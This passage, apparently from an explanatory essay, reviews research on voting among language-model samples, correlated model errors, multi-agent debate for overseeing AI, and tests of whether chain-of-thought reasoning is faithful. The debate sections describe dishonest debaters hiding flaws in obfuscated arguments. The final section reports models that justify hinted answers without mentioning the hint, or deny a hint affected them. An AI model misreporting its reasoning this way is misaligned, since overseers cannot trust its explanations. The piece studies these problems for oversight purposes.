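Fortuna and Bertalanič checked this account with 13 models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and up to 30 samples per question. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to a question and used these rates to predict how accurate a vote would be, with an average error of about half a percentage point. For the eleven models that answered before explaining themselves, going from one sample to 30 raised or lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The two models that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. Self-consistency always has the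 model reason first, so the poor results for the other eleven are not evidence against it.

### When wrong answers scatter

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of samples. If no single wrong answer appears in more than 5% of samples, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If 35% of samples give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong.

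Many maths problems are of the first kind. Correct methods all give the same number, while a slip in arithmetic could give almost any number. The bathroom scales were convincing for the same reason, because faulty scales can be wrong in many ways and so rarely show the same wrong reading.

But samples can also agree on a wrong answer in maths. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 128 problems from each of two sets of competition maths, MATH and AIME, and drew 200 samples per problem. On MATH, the most common answer was wrong for 4% to 26% of problems, depending on the model. In those cases, one wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of all the wrong samples, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME. These shares are partly a result of selection, because a wrong answer can only be the most common one if many samples give it. They still show that more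 samples wouldn't have helped.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling works in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers, not because agreement is a sign of truth. This is right about methods that use a checker, but self-consistency improves accuracy without one when the wrong answers differ from one another.

Making the samples more random doesn't solve the problem of mistakes a model is prone to make. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness for a 7-billion-parameter model, it produced the right answer at least once on more questions, but the vote among its samples was no more accurate, because most of the added variety was in wrong answers.

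### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Some systems also use the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence. They might accept an answer automatically if at least 80% of samples give it, and otherwise pass the question to a person or a more expensive model.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among samples predicts correctness. The study used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. These are older models, and OpenAI has not published their sizes. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Answers with more agreement were more often right, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

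The largest model, GPT-4.1, did badly on the science questions. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. High agreement was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when that answer was right as when it was wrong (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2). The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when the prompt asked it to reason first. Its most common answer was wrong in 28% of high-agreement cases, compared with 42% of all cases, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

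Ding found one cause by shuffling the options on 48 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although this drop is uncertain with so few questions. The model chose the same answer regardless of its position on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. So some of the original agreement came from the answers' positions rather than their content. Another fifty samples with the options in the original order could not have revealed this, just as rerunning the OPERA experiment with the same faulty clocks would not have revealed the fault.

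Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used some of the runs to estimate how often the model picked each wrong answer. They simulated independent samples with those preferences and compared them with a run they had left out. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong science answers and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences between runs could explain the rest, since each participant wrote their own prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used one fixed procedure to sample five other models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. A model's strong preference for one wrong answer is enough to produce a large wrong majority, even when the samples are otherwise independent.

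If a model always agrees with itself, agreement among its samples is useless as a measure of confidence, because the samples agree even when the answer is wrong. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports a test of five models, with five samples per question. The more often a model's samples were unanimous, the worse their agreement predicted whether the answer was right, and for the most consistent models agreement predicted this no better than chance.

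Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped once the samples consistently favored one answer used 60% fewer samples on average without increasing errors. Once one answer is far ahead, further samples are unlikely to change the result, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Questions that nobody can easily check

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried voting on yes-or-no questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, using five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 samples from each model and combined them in five ways, including a simple majority and votes that gave more weight to confident answers. Another method, the "surprisingly popular" rule, chose the answer that got more votes than the models had predicted. This rule can work with people if a few experts know the answer and know that most others will get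 it wrong.

None of the five rules reliably beat a single sample. On 100 forecasting questions, all five did about as well as guessing. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, and voting did not fix this.

The last result is less general than it looks. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which selected for misleading questions. The question sets were also small. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. On one set of factual questions, a 20-billion-parameter model's score rose from 74% with single samples to 80% with a vote. The study is good evidence against a large gain that holds across subjects, but it doesn't rule out modest gains in some of them.

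### Different models, same mistakes

Asking several models should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models, many of them commercial, and the company Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

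Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, were more alike in their mistakes. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this, since two good models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question will appear to share a mistake.

If two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, err independently and pick wrong options at random, they will be right 94% of the time when they agree. If they instead both err on 20% of questions, rather than the 9% expected from independent errors, and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, that figure falls to 83%. Kim and colleagues' 60% measures only how often models pick the same wrong option when both err, so a user also needs to know how often both err.

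Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one AI model grades another's answers. A judge that compares answers with its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models by marking correct answers wrong.

Some of the similarity between models' answers has nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35. A shared bias toward certain letters probably matters most on questions where the models are mostly guessing.

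Newer models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

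At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group has the correct answers but voting fails to select them.

### Averaging thirty guesses

Thirty samples from one language model can provide hardly more evidence than a single sample, whereas the thirty art appraisers who shared a misdated reference book still provided as much evidence as four or five independent appraisers.

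In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) showed this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eleven of them below 15 billion. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high or too low is off by 1.

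They split each error into a shared part and a random part. The shared part is the model's average error on that question, which affects all its answers to it. The random part is how far a particular answer falls from that average. If N answers are averaged on the same scale, the mean squared error over all questions is

μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, A is the variance of its average error from question to question, and B is the variance of the random part, which is the only one of the three that shrinks as the ensemble grows.

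Suppose, in round numbers, that μ is 0, A is 9 and B is 1. A single answer is then typically off by √10, or 3.16 orders of magnitude. The average of thirty answers is off by about 3.01, and even a larger team could not get below 3. The real figures were similar, with the shared part making up about 91% of the variance for the median model. That gives a team of thirty an effective number of 1.10.

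Teams of thirty reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been independent and centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Each error is capped at five orders of magnitude so that a few extreme errors can't dominate the average.

The samples shared errors because the models were wrong in a consistent way about each question, not because the samples influenced one another. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for the shared error, the remaining errors of two samples were almost uncorrelated. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the changeover at around two million, but this explained only about 17% of the shared error. Even without this tendency, different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

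Most of these models are small, and the test allowed them little reasoning and no reference works. A model that could look up the relevant quantities might have a much smaller shared error, and averaging would then matter more.

### When agents see each other's answers

Some systems let several copies of a model, or several different models, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Researchers often call this "debate", although the models don't have to defend opposite sides and there may be no judge.

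In the Fermi study, agents did this for two rounds after giving their first answers. In teams of five, the spread of answers fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave exactly the same final number on at least half of the questions. But the shared error hardly changed, and the procedure reduced a single agent's error by only 2.1% while generating fifteen times as many answers.

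The researchers also had agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. The gain in accuracy was at least as large, but the answers spread out instead of converging. Seeing other answers therefore produced the agreement, and the small improvement probably came from having another try. (A software fault showed some agents a wrong version of a teammate's answer, but the results for identical models were much the same without those teams.)

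Revision can help much more in mathematics. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's voting study, teams of five raised their accuracy on GSM8K from 34% to 62% over three rounds. But agents with one teammate gained 26.5 points and agents with 29 gained 26.6, so the number of teammates hardly mattered. Most of the models had given their first answers before reasoning, so they may have improved mainly because revision let them reason before answering. The study did not test this by having agents revise without teammates.

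Reading other answers can also reduce accuracy. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu) studied groups made up mainly of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The agents saw only how many others had chosen each option, with no arguments. Across two sets of questions, groups that started mostly right agreed on the correct answer in 71% to 100% of cases, while groups that started mostly wrong ended up correct in at most 36%. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference, and groups that mixed different models did worse than their best member.

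A system could try to block harmful revisions and allow helpful ones. Hu points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter would have to identify which original answers were right. The best signals Hu found, such as the model's stated confidence or its internal activity, did this only moderately well, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 89% of the time, where 50% is chance.

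Hu's agents had no information except other agents' votes, so the results are weak evidence about groups that exchange good arguments or new facts. They do suggest keeping the first answers, which agents give separately, because these are better evidence than agreement reached later. If ten agents agree only after reading each other's answers, their agreement is much like that of the ten art experts who had all read the same letter.

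### When mixing models helps

Simple voting among different models usually beats the average member but not the best one. The table shows results from Manrique and colleagues' law questions and from two groups of five models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's voting study, which covered maths, science and general knowledge.

| Models that voted | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
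| 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Five of the strongest small models (3–20 billion parameters) | 61.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% |
| Five models of 7–8 billion parameters | 31.9% | 42.3% | 39.8% |

Comparing a vote with its best member is a little unfair to voting, because someone who has never tested the models doesn't know which one is best. Voting is a reasonable choice in that case, and in the law study the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. But someone who has already found a clearly better model should usually rely on it, because an equal vote lets weaker models overrule it.

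Mixing models also helps with Fermi problems, but it isn't clear how much. In the study of thirty guesses, a team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but it was no better than the team that used only the best model. In the voting study, which also included some Fermi problems, combining five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 26% less error than their average member, and also beat the best of them. The two studies used different prompts, combined different models and limited extreme errors differently, so either result could be closer to what a user would see.

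A program that learns from past questions when to trust each model can get better results. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained such a program on about 3,200 questions answered by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The program used how similar the answers were, how good the reasoning seemed and how accurate each model had been on questions of that type. On 800 new questions, it was 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote.

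The philosopher Igor Douven found a similar benefit in forecasting (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 2026). He asked 15 models, from small ones with 7 billion parameters to large commercial ones, for the probability that statements about current events would turn out true. The main test used 94 statements whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. Douven scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A simple average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313. Two programs that had learned from 160 earlier questions how to weight the models scored 0.241 and 0.264, both better than any single model.

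Douven argues that the programs benefited from differences in the models' errors, not just from picking out the best forecasters. The simpler program tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (a correlation of 0.48), and its weights were almost unrelated to accuracy. It gave nine models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. With only 15 models, though, this correlation is weak evidence at best.

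Part of the gain also has a simpler explanation. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than every individual model and one of the two programs. The models must have been badly overconfident, so a program could improve on them just by making their forecasts less extreme. One formula that Douven derived from the results uses only two of the models and always gives a probability between 27% and 73%, yet it scored 0.243. Less extreme forecasts don't explain the whole gain, though, because when given one true and one false statement, the programs gave the true one the higher probability about 63% to 66% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance.

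Traders on a prediction market still did much better. On Douven's larger set of 208 questions, the market price on the newest model's training cutoff date scored 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the average of the models. The traders could follow the news up to that date, look for information others had missed and react to one another's bets.

Yang and colleagues instead use the reasoning that a vote throws away. Their system lines up the chains of thought, finds the step where they first disagree, and has another model judge which version of that step is better supported. They trained this model not to favour the more popular version. Across four kinds of multi-agent system, all built from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method was about three points more accurate than majority voting. On GSM8K problems where at least one agent was right but the majority was wrong, so that majority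 voting always fails, it found the right answer 65% of the time.

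## Debate before a judge and the weight of many arguments

A majority vote counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed an arrangement that relies on the reasons. Two AI systems argue for opposed answers, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The aim was to let people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. (This is not the "debate" among agents that exchange answers and then vote.)

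### Debate and consultancy

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a typical version in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The judge first chooses between two statements, one true and one false. The researchers then assign each statement to a separate copy of the same AI model. For three rounds, both copies write up to 100 words each at the same time, read what the other wrote and reply. The judge reads the transcript and chooses again.

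Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time.

Since neither debater chose its side, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that each has a case, as with the art dealer who could find fault with any painting. The judge can learn more from which arguments survive. Suppose each debater gives ten arguments, and 20% of arguments for true answers contain a flaw, while 60% of arguments for false ones do. Suppose also that the opponent finds 70% of the flaws and never persuades the judge of a flaw that isn't there. The opponent will then refute 14% of the arguments for a true answer and 42% of those for a false one. An argument that survives has a likelihood ratio of 0.86/0.58, or about 1.5, and a refuted one has a ratio of 0.14/0.42,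 or 1/3. If the flaws are conditionally independent and all ten arguments survive, their combined ratio is about 51.

In consultancy, only the judge looks for flaws. If the judge finds 10% of them, ten surviving arguments have a combined ratio of only 1.5.

A consultant that can choose which answer to argue for is more informative than one that is assigned an answer. If it picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 4 before it gives any arguments.

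### How people respond to the number of arguments

Judges sometimes form a view before seeing which arguments withstand rebuttal. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo compared messages containing three arguments with messages containing nine. According to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument messages. When people cared about the issue, the effect of adding arguments depended on how good the arguments were.

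A 1987 follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, made some students care by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and overall, the effect of nine did not differ significantly from that of three.

Counting arguments can be a reasonable shortcut if long lists usually come from people with strong cases, but it fails when a debater can produce a long list for either side.

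Adding arguments can also weaken a case. Weak or irrelevant information reduces the influence of strong information, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia studied lists that public agencies and a non-profit had written to encourage people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. The lists mixed strong reasons with mildly strong ones, and across four studies the milder reasons made the appeals less persuasive.

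People may average the reasons when they should add them up. If someone rates three reasons at 9 out of 10 and three more at 5, the average falls from 9 to 7. But the likelihood ratios of independent reasons multiply, so three reasons with a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 27, and three more with a ratio of 1.2 raise it to 47. A drop in confidence can still be reasonable if readers of the short list had assumed that the writer had more reasons just as good, as in some cases of the weak evidence effect.

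SmartCompany describes one of Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson's studies, in which people read an advertisement that made between one and six claims for a shampoo. They liked the shampoo most after three claims, and less after four or more. People who had to remember a seven-digit number while they read were less sceptical. CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* adds that the limit of three doesn't apply when the audience thinks the source has no motive to persuade.

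The number three probably isn't special in itself. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicated the effect only among people who weren't picturing the product. In a related experiment that the Rotman School of Management describes, 369 people read a social media post with either three or nine arguments. The researchers expected the longer post to make its writer seem more expert but also more biased, and the two impressions to cancel out.

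A buyer who is suspicious of a seller has good reason to give a fourth claim little weight, but has reason to think worse of the shampoo only if sellers of bad shampoo are more likely than sellers of good shampoo to make a fourth claim.

### How AI judges respond

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on fifteen appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The human judges had disagreed about every case, so none had an agreed right answer. Four AI models wrote submissions of up to 300 words for each party. Twenty AI judges, made up of various models with different reasoning settings, then read one submission from each side and picked a winner.

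The number of arguments significantly predicted success for 12 of the 20 set-ups. For ten of these, the side with more arguments was more likely to win. For the other two, both versions of Gemini 3 Pro, the side with fewer arguments was more likely to win. Each extra argument multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.4 for the four set-ups based on Qwen models, and by 0.8 for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

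These figures don't prove that the judges favored submissions for having more arguments. A party with a better case may have more to say, and the four advocates differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments, at 4.3 per submission compared with 3.5 to 3.8 for the others, so a judge that preferred its submissions for some other reason would also appear to prefer more arguments. An experiment that removed arguments from the same submission would separate these explanations.

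The variety of arguments mattered less. Suttle and Lillis sorted arguments by whether they appealed to the text of the law, its purpose, the wider legal system or precedent. Submissions with more than one type did significantly better with only three of the 20 judges, and by less than 4%. If variety made no difference and the 20 tests were independent, there would be about an 8% chance of at least three significant results. This is very weak evidence that AI judges reward variety. The test also covered only types of legal argument, so it doesn't show whether AI judges notice when arguments share an error.

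The argument counts are also unreliable. Two research assistants counted the arguments in the same 50 submissions, and their counts matched for only one submission, mainly because one assistant split the text more finely. The first author chose between their counts, and an AI model then counted the arguments in every submission. Its counts correlated with the chosen ones at 0.55.

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

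Early experiments gave mixed results. As Carro and colleagues recount, short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from rebuttals exposing bad arguments.

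Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning copies of GPT-4o, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Carro and colleagues tested people on less familiar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and gave each person only one session. They also tested AI judges. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each session.

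| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, scientific subjects | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, scientific subjects | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, scientific subjects | 84.9% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B, scientific subjects | 72.3% → 47.5% | not tested |

Consultancy changed accuracy little overall in the COVID-19 study because two large changes nearly cancelled out. From the results that Rahman and colleagues report, I calculate that consultants defending the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while those defending the wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%. People moved about as far towards a false answer as towards a true one, so a persuasive case from one side was little evidence that its answer was true.

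AI judges differ greatly in how they respond to a one-sided case. Suttle and Lillis gave each judge a single argument against the verdict it had reached on its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning changed its verdict 7% of the time, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning 93%. A change in these cases isn't necessarily a mistake, but a judge that nearly always changes its verdict will be a poor check on a consultant.

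The COVID-19 study is fairly good evidence that debate helps people more than consultancy does, although the advantage was clear only among people with mainstream views. The evidence from debates on scientific subjects is weaker. About 90 people judged those debates, and their initial accuracy was about nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so it would have risen even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. With so few people, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

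The title of the paper by Carro and colleagues also makes the AI judges sound worse than they were. Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people were, both before and after debate, so it had more correct answers to lose. Still, its accuracy fell after debate, though the decline was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma's fell much more. These declines show that adding a debate can make a judge less accurate.

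### When a critic can choose its side

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the assigned sides. A proposer answers a problem and defends its answer, a critic decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic. They tested five pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and on 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

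The 100-point scoring scale gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. A simpler prompt cut one of the gains to 7 points. The gains came mostly from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved.

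Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pairing where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarize the critic's view instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation fits the transcripts.

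Additional argument made little difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the programming tests, using two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate either.

This doesn't necessarily carry over to debates with assigned sides. A critic that is free to agree gives the judge information when it disagrees, especially if it also supplies a test case that the program fails. But an opponent with an assigned side will disagree whatever the truth is, so the judge has to rely on how well each side's arguments stand up to the other's.

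### Flaws that nobody can find

Rebuttal helps only if the opponent can find the flaws. When Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*.

The simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks some middle value and claims that the number has no prime factor below that value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the judge asks about one claim, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claims about each half.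 Nearly every small range the judge checks will contain no factor, just as the dishonest debater said.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so hard. They were more worried by a method that worked for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about one in a thousand. But both debaters may be unable to tell which claims are false.

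The judge could check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and one false step would sink it. If exactly one is false, 50 random checks will miss it 95% of the time, so the argument is only 1.05 times as likely to pass all 50 if every step is true. If the argument could fail only when at least 200 steps were false, it would be at least 70,000 times as likely to pass if every step were true as it would be if it failed. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive many of them.

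More checking can lead a judge who makes mistakes to reject true claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a rule under which a person accepts a model's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure. Each extra check helps catch false claims but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one. If the person wrongly fails 2% of sound steps, an argument with no errors has only a 36% chance of passing 50 checks.

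### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the problem without requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its estimate as too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A person judges the last, simple claim. The prover gains points for correctly identifying which way the estimates are wrong, and more points when the error is larger.

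Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. The estimator can also say that the whole argument fails, because it needs all ten subclaims to be true.

The proposal comes with a mathematical guarantee, which rests on two main assumptions about honest provers. They must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and their argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

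probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. If it says that most studies of a drug found a benefit, and two thirds of them did, ρ is only 4. If just 50 of 99 studies did, ρ is 50, because losing any one of the 50 would overturn the majority.

An honest prover can lose if the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, but an honest estimator can still win on average against unstable arguments for false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to risk rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones because their method can't tell true and false unstable arguments apart. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper by changing the definition of stability.

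The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover might still win with a false answer to a particular question.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. In its version, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive, or can choose a subclaim to examine. Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support a conclusion, when no more than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be wrongly counted as support, so an opponent who randomly picks one of the papers counted as support has at least a 25% chance of exposing a false claim.

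This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But the chance of finding the flaw shrinks with each level of the argument. With five levels and a ρ of 4 at each, one run has at least a one in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, so the debate may need thousands of runs. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them.

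### When one of ten arguments fails

Suppose a judge hears ten arguments for an answer and one turns out to be flawed. How much confidence the judge should lose depends first on who looked for flaws and which arguments they checked. In the table, as before, 20% of arguments for true answers and 60% of arguments for false answers are flawed. The judge starts at even odds.

| What happened | Probability that the answer is true |
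|---|---|
| The judge checked one argument at random and it failed | 25% |
| The opponent examined all ten, could attack only one, and refuted it | 44% |
| The opponent could attack all ten and refuted one | 92% |
| The opponent could attack all ten and refuted three | 37% |

In the first case, the judge should give the other nine arguments no weight yet, because nobody has tested them. In the third, an opponent has tried and failed to refute each of the nine. The judge should then be less confident than the 98% warranted if all ten had survived, but has no reason to discount the nine. A debater who wins one exchange and claims to have defeated the whole case is asking the judge to confuse these situations.

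Refuting one argument should also reduce the weight of any others that share its error. Suppose a debater gives ten arguments that a painting is a forgery, and the opponent refutes one by showing that the laboratory contaminated its samples. If five of the other arguments relied on the same samples, they now count for nothing too. The remaining four still count, but the probability of forgery drops from 92% to about 62%. If the opponent had instead shown that the signature was normal, the arguments about the pigment and canvas would have kept their weight.

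How much one failed point matters also depends on the structure of the case. If the ten points are steps in a chain, the other nine can't support the conclusion without the one that failed. If they are ten studies offered as a majority, the judge should check how many could fail before the majority is lost.

A refutation can also damage the debater's credibility. If the opponent shows that a debater invented a laboratory report, the judge should give much less weight to any other report that rests on that debater's word. But the judge can still count an argument that anyone can check, such as a date on the canvas that is later than the painter's death. And if a debater would have been just as willing to invent a report for the other side, the invented report is hardly evidence against forgery.

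## Checking whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer

In a debate, an opponent attacks each argument and the judge sees which ones survive. Someone who questions a single model has only its chain of thought and its answer. Suppose an auditor who wants to know how far to trust a model gives it a file about the suspect painting and asks twenty times whether the painting is a forgery. The model answers yes every time, but its reasons differ. Some chains of thought rely on the pigment, some on the brushwork, and others on the canvas or the missing ownership records.

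The file may contain several kinds of good evidence, each of which leads to the right answer. But it may also contain an email in which a buyer refers to "the fake", and that email could determine the answer before the model writes anything. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the samples would then contain different arguments for the same answer. The chains of thought would be post-hoc reasoning, and all twenty together would be no stronger evidence than one verdict.

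Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Although a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not have caused the answer, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues noted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains of thought short after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the other eight probably played no part in producing it.

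They added that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. An expert may reach a verdict by recognizing modern pigment at a glance, and only afterward explain that the pigment is modern, which is the real reason for the verdict.

### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the question that shouldn't matter, then see whether it changes the answer and whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) traces this method partly to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. That study showed that models can justify an answer suggested by a hint without mentioning the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had affected their answers.

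In Mirtaheri and Belkin's version, the researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A. They then ask it again once for each option, adding a hint that favours that option, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model still answers A despite a hint for B, the response is "resistant". If the model switches to B, the response is "motivated". If the hint favours A and the model answers A again, the response is "aligned". A reader who sees only one chain of thought may be unable to tell a motivated response from an aligned one, because both defend the hinted answer.

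Unlike the stocking study, this method can test individual answers, because the researchers can ask the same model the same question without the hint. They also turned off the random choice of words, so ordinary variation between samples can't explain a change. If a model was almost equally likely to give different answers, any small change to the prompt might still change its answer. But the answer would then often switch to an option that the hint didn't favour, and such switches were uncommon.

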